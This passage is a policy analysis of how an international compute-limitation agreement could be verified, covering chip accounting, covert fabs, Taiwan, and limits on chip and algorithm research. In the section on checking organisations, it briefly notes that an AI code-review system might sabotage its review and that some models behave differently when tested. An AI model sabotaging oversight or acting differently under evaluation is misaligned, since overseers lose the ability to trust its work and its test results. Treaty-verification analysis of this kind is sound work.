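The 1987 INF Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range land-based missiles, allowed thirteen years of inspections at former production sites. Inspectors could watch the fence and gates of a missile plant around the clock, an arrangement called perimeter and portal monitoring. They weighed any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile and X-rayed some of them, but they could not enter the plant.

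American inspectors at the Votkinsk missile plant in Russia faced a problem much like the one phone chips pose. The plant had made the banned SS-20 and still made the permitted SS-25, whose first stage looked similar from the outside. Monitoring the gate let the inspectors tell the two missiles apart without learning how the Soviet Union built them.

Chip inspectors could use the same method at a packaging plant, but they would have to search much more than large vehicles, because a standard box of 25 finished wafers can be carried by hand and holds about 1,250 H100-equivalents in the example. They would also have to count permitted goods, whereas the INF inspectors only had to confirm that no banned missile left. Monitoring one plant's gate would not reveal anything about other sites. The treaty ended in 2019, long after the inspections had stopped, after the United States accused Russia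 of deploying a banned missile.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) offers a closer model for the accounts. Its inspectors take the nuclear material a plant had at the start of a period, add what came in, and subtract what went out and what is still there at the end. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". The table of memory stacks above uses the same method. The agency supports its accounts with over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals, according to a passage quoted by Scher and colleagues. They also note that the agency advises on how to design plants that are easy to inspect, which would be useful for the next generation of chip factories.

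Chips are in one way easier to account for than plutonium, because they are separate objects that inspectors can count exactly. A large reprocessing plant handles about eight tonnes of plutonium a year, much of it dissolved in liquid, so a measurement error of 1% amounts to 80 kilograms. The IAEA assumes that eight kilograms could be enough for a bomb. However, chips are harder to detect when someone carries them out of a plant, because they don't give off radiation that detectors at the gate could pick up, as plutonium does.

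Accounts can also show that something is missing without showing where it went. In 1992 IAEA tests indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The inspectors asked to visit two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. A chip agreement would need a rule for this situation, such as halting production at the plant until the manufacturer explains what is missing.

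### China's own supply chain

Cross-checking works well today partly because TSMC is in Taiwan and two of the three memory makers are Korean, so companies under different governments would have to cooperate to give a false account. China is trying to bring every step within its borders, and if it succeeds, a single government could tell the logic, memory and packaging plants to falsify their records together.

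In 2022 SMIC, China's leading foundry, sold 7-nanometre chips made without EUV machines. It uses immersion machines instead and exposes the most detailed layers two to four times. The extra steps are expensive and cause more defects. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%.

SMIC's main AI customer is Huawei, which designs the Ascend chips. Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 of them in 2025, mostly using TSMC-made dies that it had stockpiled before sanctions. It aimed to make 1.6 million logic dies in 2026. An Ascend die is equivalent to about 0.4 H100s, so this target comes to 640,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's chips alone would therefore nearly fill the quota of 660,000 that China would receive under the proportional system described earlier.

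Lithography does not seem to limit Huawei's chip production. With 60 dies per wafer and a 20% yield, Huawei would need about 133,000 wafers to make 1.6 million working dies. The immersion machines China bought in 2024 alone could process at most 2.7 million wafers a year, according to figures from Fedasiuk and Torres, though they claim several million. That maximum assumes the machines never stop, but even a tenth of it would be ample.

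Memory is probably the tighter limit. US restrictions on HBM exports in December 2024 sharply reduced China's supply, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's target requires 6.4 million stacks, at four per die. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory chips, has been developing HBM, but the number of working stacks it can make is the least certain part of the Chinese supply chain. If CXMT cannot make several million a year, Huawei has to rely on old stock or smuggled memory, and inspectors could learn a lot about Huawei's production by monitoring CXMT.

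The low yields also make Chinese output harder to verify. If SMIC made those 133,000 wafers at a yield of 30% but declared 20%, it would hide 800,000 dies, or a third of its true output. Understating TSMC's higher yield by ten points would hide only a seventh of its output. Inspectors would therefore need to collect the rejects in Chinese plants from the start rather than rely on comparing records.

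China is also becoming less dependent on foreign machines. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reports that the country now mass-produces its own DUV machines. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a secret project in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. According to Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025), former ASML engineers worked on it under false names and used parts from older ASML machines.

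The official goal is to make working chips on the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic, according to the newsletter *Weekly*. Even 2030 may be optimistic, since ASML had a working prototype in 2001 and didn't get to commercial chips until 2019, although it had nobody to copy. For the next few years, an agreement can probably rely on ASML's records to find every EUV machine that produces chips in quantity. After that, inspectors would also need access to Chinese toolmakers.

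### Could a state build a secret plant?

Koopmanschap and Barten think a covert plant for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for some years. If training methods improve enough, a violator will need fewer or weaker chips, and a smaller plant might be enough. They argue that this plant would still be easier to find than a hidden data centre of equal importance.

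The argument is convincing for chips like Nvidia's, but less so for older processes. A fast immersion DUV machine can in theory make 2.4 million exposures a year. At half that rate and about 100 exposures per wafer, one machine could print 12,000 wafers a year. With 60 dies per wafer and a 30% yield, that would produce 216,000 working dies, or about 86,000 H100-equivalents. China has several hundred DUV machines, and one missing machine could matter a great deal.

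Besides a lithography machine, a plant needs many other tools for etching, coating and measuring wafers, as well as very pure water, steady electricity and filtered air. It also needs experienced staff, since much of the skill comes only with years of practice, according to a primer by IAPS, a research institute. Scher and Thiergart suggest tracking the hundreds to thousands of experts who could contribute to AI development or advanced chipmaking. The 216,000 dies would also require 864,000 memory stacks, about 2% of all the stacks in the worked example. Inspectors who could account for stacks to within 0.5% would notice if someone had diverted that many.

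Some technologies might remove the need for a lithography machine. Electron-beam tools, for example, draw circuits directly on the wafer without a mask, but CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* explains that they are far too slow for volume production because they work point by point.

A state could disguise a chip plant more easily than hide it. In 2023, the American chip industry's trade association said that Huawei was assembling a secret network of factories, including some that had belonged to other firms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions*. SemiAnalysis describes two SMIC plants joined by an overhead track that carries wafers between them. They operate as one factory, but US regulators treat them as two and apply the strictest sanctions to only one. An agreement should therefore define a plant by where wafers move during production,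 regardless of who owns each building.

The most plausible secret plant in the next few years would be a small 7-nanometre line in a country that already has trained staff and spare machines. Draft agreements tend to name EUV machines as the key equipment to track, but such a line could run without them. Members should also register the immersion machines already in use and require proof when an owner says one has been scrapped.

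### Taiwan

TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, so any count of them depends on access to its plants, most of which are in Taiwan. China claims Taiwan, and the United States does not formally recognise it as a state. Its disputed status is a serious problem for the draft by Scher and colleagues, which allows only members to own or operate AI chip plants, and only under international supervision. Sales of chipmaking equipment to anyone outside a member state would normally be refused, so if Taiwan were left out, ASML could no longer supply TSMC.

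The most practical way to cover Taiwan's chip plants is to attach the obligations to a list of named plants and let the inspectorate agree on access with whoever controls each site. Beijing would almost certainly refuse to sign if Taiwan joined as a member, and neither Taipei nor Washington would accept China declaring the plants as its own. The agreement could state that the list has no bearing on sovereignty.

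Although Taiwan lost its place in the United Nations in 1971, the IAEA still inspects its nuclear facilities under an arrangement that includes the United States. Taiwan also belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", a term that avoids calling it a state.

The nuclear precedent does not settle who should inspect TSMC's factories. As one of the two governments running the chip agreement, China would want its own evidence of TSMC's output, but Taiwan would not want Chinese officials inside factories whose methods SMIC is trying to match. Inspectors from third countries could inspect the factories, while Chinese experts checked sealed camera recordings and tested randomly chosen chips elsewhere. China would have to offer the same access to its own plants in return.

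A blockade of Taiwan or a war there would stop inspections of its chip factories, though it would probably stop production too. Governments would then rush to build replacement plants at home. The agreement should establish in advance that inspectors may enter those plants before production begins, and it should specify whether the plants receive Taiwan's unused quota.

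## Restricting research into better chips

A production cap limits how much computing power factories add each year, but new chips can still use less electricity and space than older ones. An agreement could slow that improvement by restricting three kinds of research. Process research improves how factories make chips, for example by printing smaller transistors. Design research finds ways to arrange those transistors so that a chip does more AI calculations per watt or dollar. Consumer-hardware research could make gaming cards and home computers good enough to train advanced models.

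### What the draft restricts and why

Article VIII of the draft by Scher and colleagues restricts "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or chip components" and the design of faster or more efficient AI chips. The article does not list consumer hardware, but the drafters mention it as a category that members might add if home computers became a problem for verification.

A division of the agreement's technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research, or supply tools for it. Therefore, a company could not avoid the rule by splitting a project across several countries.

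The drafters restrict design research mainly because efficient chips make a data centre easier to conceal. They restrict process research because inspectors can track AI chips only while a few large, complex plants make them, and a new manufacturing method could let someone bypass those plants. Barnett considers this unlikely in the near term, because new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. During a pause of a few years, a ban on process research would therefore mainly slow the ordinary improvements that also make chips more efficient.

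### How fast chips improve

Performance per chip has grown about 60% a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Some of that growth came from calculating with shorter numbers, but developers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, so there is little room to go further. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* found growth of 36% a year for 16-bit numbers alone, which may be the better guide to the next few years.

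Estimates of growth in computation per watt differ too. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years, which is consistent with 40% annual growth. The newer overview also gives 40%, but its doubling time of 2.7 years corresponds to only 29% a year. It also reports that Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020. That is growth of about 32% a year, so the true rate may be closer to 29% than to 40%.

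Most of the gain in chips' energy efficiency seems to come from design, so a ban on research into manufacturing processes alone would leave most of the improvement in place. TSMC says that its 2-nanometre process uses 25% to 30% less power than its 3-nanometre process at the same speed. The two went into mass production about three years apart, so manufacturing improved efficiency by only 10% to 13% a year.

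Progress is also uneven. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Depending on when it started, a one-year freeze could therefore prevent almost no progress or delay a whole generation of chips.

### A data centre after five years

Suppose a state wants to hide a data centre with 10,000 B200s. Each counts as about 2.25 H100-equivalents and draws 1,000 watts, so the chips need 10 megawatts (MW). Epoch AI's *AI energy use* attributes about 40% of an AI data centre's power to the chips themselves, so the whole site would draw about 25 MW. At 40% of full speed, the data centre could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 129 days.

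The table shows what a site with the same computing capacity would need in five years. The slow case uses annual gains of 36% in performance per chip and 29% in computation per watt, and the fast case uses 60% and 40%. Each rack holds 72 chips and takes up three square metres, including aisle space.

| | Today, or after a five-year freeze | Five years of slow improvement | Five years of fast improvement |
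|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | 2,150 | 950 |
| Racks | 139 | 30 | 13 |
| Floor space for racks | 420 m² | 90 m² | 40 m² |
| Power for the site | 25 MW | 6.9 MW | 4.6 MW |

If chips kept improving, the racks would fit in a flat instead of filling a basketball court, and the site would use 72% to 81% less power. The extra space needed for cooling equipment and transformers would shrink roughly in line with the power. If a state instead filled the 25 MW site with the new chips, the same training run would take 24 to 36 days.

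The freeze in this example stops at the B200, but chip companies always have later models in development. If members banned only new projects, one or two more generations would probably reach the market. To get the full effect, they would have to forbid plants from making any design not already on sale.

Better training methods would shrink a hidden site much more than better chips would. If methods became three times as efficient each year, then after five years 41 B200s could do the work that takes 10,000 today. The site would need about 100 kilowatts with today's chips, or 20 to 30 kilowatts with improved ones, and would be very hard to find in either case. A freeze on chip research therefore gives little protection against hidden projects unless members also restrict algorithm research.

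### Consumer hardware

The best gaming cards have roughly a fifth of an H100's speed with 16-bit numbers. If their speed grows 36% a year, one card would almost match an H100 in five years. Few proposals deal with this. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only the draft by Scher and colleagues controls exports of non-AI chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists limits on sales of gaming cards and personal computers, possibly with monitoring, but rates their technological readiness as low.

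Inspectors could not visit every home with a gaming card, so members would have to control what manufacturers build. Software limits are unlikely to be enough. In 2021 Nvidia began selling cards that slowed down when they detected cryptocurrency mining. Within weeks it accidentally released software that removed the limit on one model, and by the following year outside programmers had bypassed it on most of the others. A physical limit, such as less memory or no fast links between cards, would be much harder to undo.

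### Where research leaves evidence

| Stage | What it leaves behind | How inspectors could check |
|---|---|---|
| Early design | Notes and simulations on ordinary computers | Interviews, company records |
| Detailed design | Software logs, files and large teams | Reports from software firms and foundries |
| Process research | Test wafers and special equipment | Visits to laboratories and pilot lines |
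| Submission to a plant | Layout files and photomasks | Comparison with approved designs |
| Finished chip | The chip itself | Speed and power tests, teardown |

Early chip design leaves almost no physical trace, because a few engineers can compare circuit arrangements in simulations on ordinary servers. Scher suggests that organisations doing high-risk work register their research plans in advance and keep records for inspectors. Registration mostly prevents accidental violations, but it also makes it harder for an offender to claim a misunderstanding. Several employees could also sign statements that no banned work is under way, although he expects this to fail against a highly competent adversary. A small team that kept no records could probably go unnoticed, but it would have only a plan for a chip.

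Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to convert a description of what a chip should do into a layout of billions of transistors that a factory can make. The main suppliers are Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. Scher proposes that these suppliers help the inspectorate restrict their tools to legitimate organisations doing permitted work. Licence records can show who used which tool and for how long, but engineers also use the same tools to design phone and car chips, so inspectors would have to look at the project itself. The suppliers' records would not cover pirated copies or Chinese software.

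Restricting access to process design kits would be a stronger control. A foundry's kit contains the measurements, spacing rules and electrical models for one of its processes, and customers need it to prepare a layout for that process. The foundry could give kits only to people with approval for a specific project. Some detailed work could continue without a foundry's help, because university researchers often use invented kits that imitate a modern process. However, the resulting designs would need substantial rework before a plant could make them.

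The foundry then receives the complete layout, so inspectors could review a design before any chips are made. They could estimate the chip's speed from the number and size of its matrix circuits, and store a cryptographic fingerprint of each approved file to detect later changes. Designers often revise layouts to fix faults, so inspectors would have to distinguish repairs from improvements. Inspectors would also see some of the industry's most valuable secrets, so companies would want the review done at the foundry, on computers with no outside connection.

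Once a chip has been made, a laboratory can measure its speed and power use, then open the package and photograph the circuits layer by layer. Private firms already do this. In 2023 the Canadian company TechInsights took apart Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone and found a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. A teardown needs no cooperation from the manufacturer, so it is especially useful where one government controls the designer, the software supplier and the foundry. But the laboratory has to obtain a chip first, and a secret military programme would not sell its chips.

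Process research is easier to find than design research because engineers have to test their ideas on real wafers with expensive equipment. The staff are harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues count about a million employees at the main hardware companies, of whom perhaps a few thousand are crucial researchers. They suggest monitoring the companies instead of individuals, since a small group would have trouble building a chip plant without the rest of the industry.

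### What a freeze would cost

Chip research benefits everyone who uses computers, including hospitals and laboratories. If performance per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year, computation that costs a medical research group $100 today would cost about $14 in five years. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate, 36% to 66% a year, gives a range of $8 to $21. A freeze would eliminate most of that saving. The draft permits AI research for specific uses such as drug discovery, but researchers would have to do it on more expensive hardware.

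How a freeze on chip research would affect energy use depends on what else the agreement covers. AI data centres had a power capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. So far, companies have used efficiency gains to run more computation, and total consumption has risen. If a production cap held total computing power constant, the gains would save electricity instead. Once owners had replaced every chip with one five years more advanced, the same amount of computing would need 6 to 8 gigawatts. A research freeze would give up this saving. Because it adds little to a cap set in H100-equivalents, its main remaining benefit would be that hidden data centres would have to be larger.

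A second objection is that nobody can cleanly separate AI chip research from the rest of the semiconductor industry. The process that makes a denser AI chip also gives a phone a longer battery life, and the companies that supply memory for AI chips also supply it for phones, cars and game consoles. The draft's term "AI-relevant chips" could cover almost all advanced process research. Drafters could narrow the rule to methods that would let small or unmonitored plants make AI chips, and leave general improvements unrestricted. Design research is easier to separate because AI chips have circuits for matrix operations, but graphics processors and some scientific computers have them too, so some cases would still be disputed.

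The freeze could also hinder the agreement's own inspections. Chips with secure built-in monitoring would let inspectors check remotely how owners use them, but a freeze on all design work would prevent anyone from designing those chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Aarne and others that developing mechanisms that could withstand covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years. Getting new chips with these mechanisms into use might take four years. The drafters think engineers could retrofit existing chips in one or two years, provided inspectors were already tracking them.

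Article VIII leaves room for this work because it restricts faster and more efficient chips but does not mention secure ones. Article VII requires the technical body to lead research on better monitoring. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors in chip plants check that manufacturers include the agreed features. Chips designed only for inference are a harder case. They would help enforce a training cap because they could not train models efficiently, and *Technical Requirements* rates them as closer to ready than built-in monitoring. But they would probably also run models more efficiently than general-purpose chips, so the draft could prohibit them.

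Owners would also need a reason to buy secure chips. If a secure chip performed no better than the one it replaced, many owners would keep the old one until it failed. Members would then have to require replacement by a fixed date or allow secure chips to be modestly more efficient.

### Ban, licences or a performance ceiling

Members could ban the research outright, require a licence for each project, or leave research unrestricted and limit the performance of the chips that factories may make.

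| | Full ban | Licences | Performance ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members control | All work on better AI chips | Each design or process project | Chips that plants may produce |
| Main check | Interviews, records and intelligence | Project reviews, software and foundry records | Design review, tests and teardowns |
| Secure chips | Need an exemption | Allowed with approval | Allowed up to the limit |
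| Main weakness | Early work is hard to detect | Officials must judge each project | Better designs can wait for the agreement to end |

US chip export rules are the closest test of a performance ceiling. In October 2022 they restricted chips that combined high speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's speed but had slower links. A year later the government dropped the condition about links and added a limit on performance per unit of chip area. Nvidia then offered the H20, which was much slower at arithmetic but had fast memory and was well suited to inference. The government restricted that too in April 2025. Designers will build up to any limit, so the rules have to cover every feature that matters.

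A compute agreement should limit performance per watt as well as per chip. If it limited only performance per chip, a designer could make a chip that matched today's speed on a fifth of the power, and a hidden data centre would get the full benefit of that saving. The limit per watt also prevents designers from evading the rule by splitting one fast chip into several slower ones. A B200 scores about 36,000, or 36 per watt, on the scoring system in the earlier treaty draft, and members could use those figures as the ceiling. The agreement would also need separate limits on memory and links, because capacity for running AI agents has grown much faster than arithmetic speed.

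Testers would have to measure efficiency at several settings. Most chips do more computation per watt when they run slowly, so a manufacturer could submit a chip set to its least efficient speed and let buyers slow it down later. The ceiling should apply to the chip's highest efficiency at any setting the hardware allows.

A ceiling would still let researchers spend years on designs that nobody is allowed to build. A state that left the agreement could send the best designs to its factories at once, although making the chips would still take several months. Under a full ban, it would have to restart the research first. That advantage depends on how well the ban is enforced, and inspectors are less likely to detect early design work than any other part of the research.

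For most agreements, a performance ceiling on finished chips is the better choice, with licences for secure and inference-only designs that need to exceed it. Inspectors can enforce the ceiling at the foundries, where they would already be counting chips, and research on chips for phones and cars could continue. A ban on new manufacturing methods is worth adding if members intend the halt to last for decades, because such methods usually take that long to mature.

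## Restricting research that makes training cheaper

Better training methods weaken a limit on hardware much faster than better chips do. Of the five proposals compared earlier, only the draft by Scher and colleagues directly restricts the research behind those methods. The drafters worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate by Ho and others that the transformer alone cut the operations needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. Inspectors might get no warning of another such change. The drafters also want the power to restrict work on other kinds of AI, such as systems modelled on the brain, in case one of them needs far fewer chips.

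### Controlled research, prohibited research and approved techniques

Article VIII restricts algorithm research on training general-purpose models if it would significantly raise their capability or dramatically reduce the computing they need. It also restricts algorithm research on training a model across scattered sites or getting around the training cap. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, stays legal if it does not advance general abilities.

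The technical body's Research Controls division would sort this work into two categories, as it would chip research. States would have to monitor *controlled* research and let the division review it, and they would have to prevent *prohibited* research. The draft does not assign any topic to either category, and the division could change the boundary between them later.

A developer could not tell from the article whether it would be legal to improve software for running teams of AI agents. Such improvements can raise capability without changing a model's parameters. The article refers to methods for training models, but the drafters' notes also mention advances in inference. Members should settle the question before they sign, because many more companies build agent software than train frontier models.

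The draft backs up the research rules with an AI Technique Whitelist, which names the methods that developers may use in training runs above 10²² FLOP. The list would cover the model's structure, how its parameters are adjusted, how data is prepared, and how software divides work among chips. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check the code against the list before a run, and inspectors from either country could refuse approval. The technical body could approve a set of small changes in advance.

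This check is useful even if inspectors miss the research itself, because a team that developed a new method in secret still could not use it openly on a declared cluster, where most of the world's AI computing would be. Scher considers this kind of review especially valuable. The check does not cover undeclared clusters or runs below 10²² FLOP, and inspectors would need enough expertise to recognise a new method disguised as an old one.

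### Training across scattered sites

In ordinary training, chips combine their adjustments to the model after every step, which is impractical across scattered sites. Newer methods let each site train separately for hundreds of steps before combining adjustments.

Suppose 50 sites with 16 H100s each train a model with 50 billion parameters. If each site processes a million tokens per step, a step takes about 47 seconds at 40% of full speed. The adjustments take up 100 gigabytes as 16-bit numbers, and a connection of one gigabit per second needs 800 seconds to send them:

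Exchange after every step: 800 of every 847 seconds spent waiting, or 94%

Exchange after every 500 steps: 800 of every 24,200 seconds spent waiting, or 3%

The draft's limit on memory would still constrain such a network. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and standard training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter, so each site could hold a model of at most 80 billion parameters. Research into dividing one model among several sites, or into training with fewer bytes per parameter, would let the network train larger models.

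Progress in this field would also weaken limits on the bandwidth between declared chips. Scher (2025) describes these limits as a way to stop separate groups of chips from training a model together while still letting them run models, in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the treaty.

However, a ban could only prevent further improvements, because Google DeepMind researchers described their method, DiLoCo, in a public paper in 2023. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* leaves estimating the compute needed to develop such methods to future work, so inspectors do not know how much hardware they would be looking for. Even so, this is the easiest research restriction to justify, because the field is narrow and directly affects whether inspectors can enforce the rest of the agreement.

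### How much computing the research needs

Inspectors have a better chance of detecting research that needs a lot of hardware. Barnett studied 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used to pre-train Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the models that preceded them, and found that about half needed no more than eight H100s. For each innovation, he took the paper that introduced it, added up the operations used in its experiments, and recorded the total speed of the hardware. A cap on total operations at the amount OpenAI needed to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model, would also have allowed about half of the innovations.

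The transformer was one of the advances that needed little compute. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced it took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and ran on eight chips whose combined speed was less than a tenth of an H100's. One H100 could do the same work in 28 hours.

A cap on experimental computing could limit either a researcher's total operations or the hardware available at one time, and each would stop different work. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and need only a short test, but that test may need many chips. Researchers tested ZeRO, a way to spread the memory load of training across a cluster, on hardware equal to about 50 H100s. A cap on operations would have allowed that test, while a limit of eight H100s would have prevented it.

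Barnett's figures could be too low or too high. They could be too low because papers rarely report failed attempts, and his sample excludes post-training and the methods that closed companies keep secret. They could be too high because the researchers he studied had plenty of chips. Under a cap, they would run smaller experiments and abandon weak ideas sooner. Among innovations that required more than negligible compute, he found that the number of operations used had grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued until 2028, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and caps at those levels might slow progress. But this trend reflects how much compute researchers use when it is available, and they may need much less.

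The draft by Scher and colleagues would leave 16 H100s in private hands, twice as many as in Barnett's strict example. At 40% of full speed, those chips perform 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, enough to repeat the transformer experiments 5,000 times. Any hardware cap that inspectors could realistically enforce would therefore permit much of the research that the drafters want to stop.

Counting innovations ignores how much they differ in value, though. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements had made training less than twice as efficient. The transformer itself was the main exception, because its advantage over the older LSTM grew with scale.

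For the larger training runs of 2023, at about 10²² FLOP, the researchers estimate that the transformer gave a 352-fold gain in training efficiency, and a better balance between model size and training data gave another 3.7-fold. The other changes they studied gave only a further 2.6-fold gain combined. These estimates depend on the long extrapolation described earlier, and they don't cover the period since developers began training models to reason at length.

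Research on how to balance model size and data illustrates what a cap on experiments might do. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised developers to put most of any extra computing into larger models and relatively little into more data. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that the two should grow together. Later studies traced OpenAI's mistake partly to the small size of the models it had tested.

Similarly, a team limited to eight H100s could have developed the transformer without recognising its full value, because in small tests it would have looked only about eight times as efficient as the LSTM. If future breakthroughs are similar, a cap would slow progress more than Barnett's count implies. Drafters can't rely on this pattern, though, because the next breakthrough may work just as well on small models.

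### Checking people and organisations

In the 2025 talk, Scher called verification of the research ban one of the weak points of the plan. His 2026 paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 mechanisms that could help, grouped by what inspectors would be checking:

| Target | Mechanisms | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Small teams leave few traces |
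| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, monitoring software, research records, tests of models | Staff can do forbidden work elsewhere |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training code and data, monitoring of what models are asked to do | Undeclared chips escape the check |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Securing models that can do AI research, keeping algorithms secret | Published methods stay public |

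Five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. For example, public warnings from national leaders discourage violations but do not detect them. The second group also includes the checks on chip-design software and factories covered in the previous section.

The task is manageable mainly because few people do this research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model.

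Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to detect covert projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the money it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement would need its own fund, because exposing a secret government project would not produce a fine to share. Article X of the draft would void non-disclosure agreements that prevent people from reporting violations, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

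Whistleblowing works much better against large projects than small ones. Suppose each member of a project has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is 95% with 150 members, but only 18% with 10. Each person's chance of reporting could be far lower in a country that imprisons informants' relatives. A report also has to lead to an inspection, which under the draft both the United States and China would have to approve, so either could block an inspection of its own laboratories.

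Inspectors could interview people who used to work on frontier models about what they do now. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. The draft lets an official from the researcher's own country oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but that official could also intimidate the researcher if their government has something to hide. Interviews are most useful alongside employment records. If twenty specialists in training methods leave their companies in the same month and nobody can explain where they went, inspectors have a reason to look further. Scher also lists lie detectors, but the US National Research Council concluded in 2003 that research had not shown them to be reliable for screening.

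The draft would place resident auditors from the United States and China at declared organisations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor at an AI company would have a harder job, because a new training method may begin as a conversation, without the gauges and logbooks that a reactor has. Auditors would need enough expertise to recognise such a method, and would learn valuable commercial secrets while doing their work.

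Automated code review avoids part of that problem. An AI system would read the company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only suspected violations to the inspectors. If 5,000 researchers each submitted ten changes a day and the system wrongly flagged one in a thousand, people would have to examine 50 false alarms a day, which is feasible. Proving that the company submitted all its code is harder. The company might also trick the AI system, or the system might sabotage the review. Reviewing the code that runs on declared chips would help detect missing submissions, since inspectors could then catch the company running something it had not submitted.

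Inspectors could also test new models for capability gains that the declared training doesn't explain. If a model trained with 10²³ FLOP matched one that took 3 × 10²³ FLOP before the agreement, its developer would have cut the compute needed by two-thirds. That improvement could come from banned research, better data, or training on a stronger model's answers. Test results may also be unreliable, because some recent models can tell when they are being tested and may behave differently. Researchers also can't predict precisely how well a model should perform. A surprising result is therefore grounds for an investigation, but not proof of a violation. Inspectors also cannot use this method to detect models they never see.

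Scher guesses that 1% to 10% of research effort would survive a ban, depending on how credible enforcement is. Ten percent of 5,000 researchers is still 500 people, more than three times Luan's number. Criminal law would probably deter companies and universities, but not scientists working secretly under their own government's orders.

### When AI systems do the research

These methods assume that people do most of the research. Scher and colleagues make the same assumption. They leave inference largely unrestricted because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem capable enough to advance AI research substantially.

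The companies now report that their models can do some of their research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that its Claude models "lead" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Humans still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, also from September, announced an "automated research intern" that can complete well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to do. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities.

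Outside researchers have reason to doubt that such figures mean AI progress is already accelerating itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would accelerate without any growth in staff or training compute, roughly the situation chip controls would create. In their model, this requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate a gain of about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. They stress that the data and the model are both very uncertain, and that the gain has been rising.

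AI may help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making existing software faster. That kind of progress can run out. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI research can at most double its efficiency on that chip. Experiments may be another bottleneck, because an AI system that proposes a thousand new methods still needs chips to test them. Cunningham and colleagues note that attempts to measure how far AI labour can replace experimental computing have been inconclusive.

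A result below the 15% threshold should give drafters little reassurance. It implies that AI-led research would gradually slow down under a freeze on staff and chips rather than stop, so fixed limits could still become too loose within a few years.

Automation also reduces the number of people a secret project needs. With the 100-billion-parameter example model, 16 H100s at a tenth of full speed could produce 8,000 tokens a second, enough for 160 copies working at 50 tokens a second each. The copies would need more chips for experiments, but the project might employ only a few people, leaving fewer potential whistleblowers. In Scher's view, secret data centres then become an even greater danger, because a violator with enough computing power no longer needs many experts.

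Such a project would also need a model that is good at AI research. Scher suggests that an agreement could keep new models from becoming that good, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of their training data and capping their scores on tests of AI research. Those limits would not affect models that already exist, so the longer an agreement is delayed, the harder it will be to verify. Developers could protect the parameters of their strongest models, although Scher doubts that company security would stop a determined state.

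### Objections to limits on research

A research ban would restrict what people may publish and teach, and American courts have never settled how far a government can go in doing that. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before a higher court could rule. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules on encryption software. An appeals court agreed that his code was protected speech, but then withdrew the decision.

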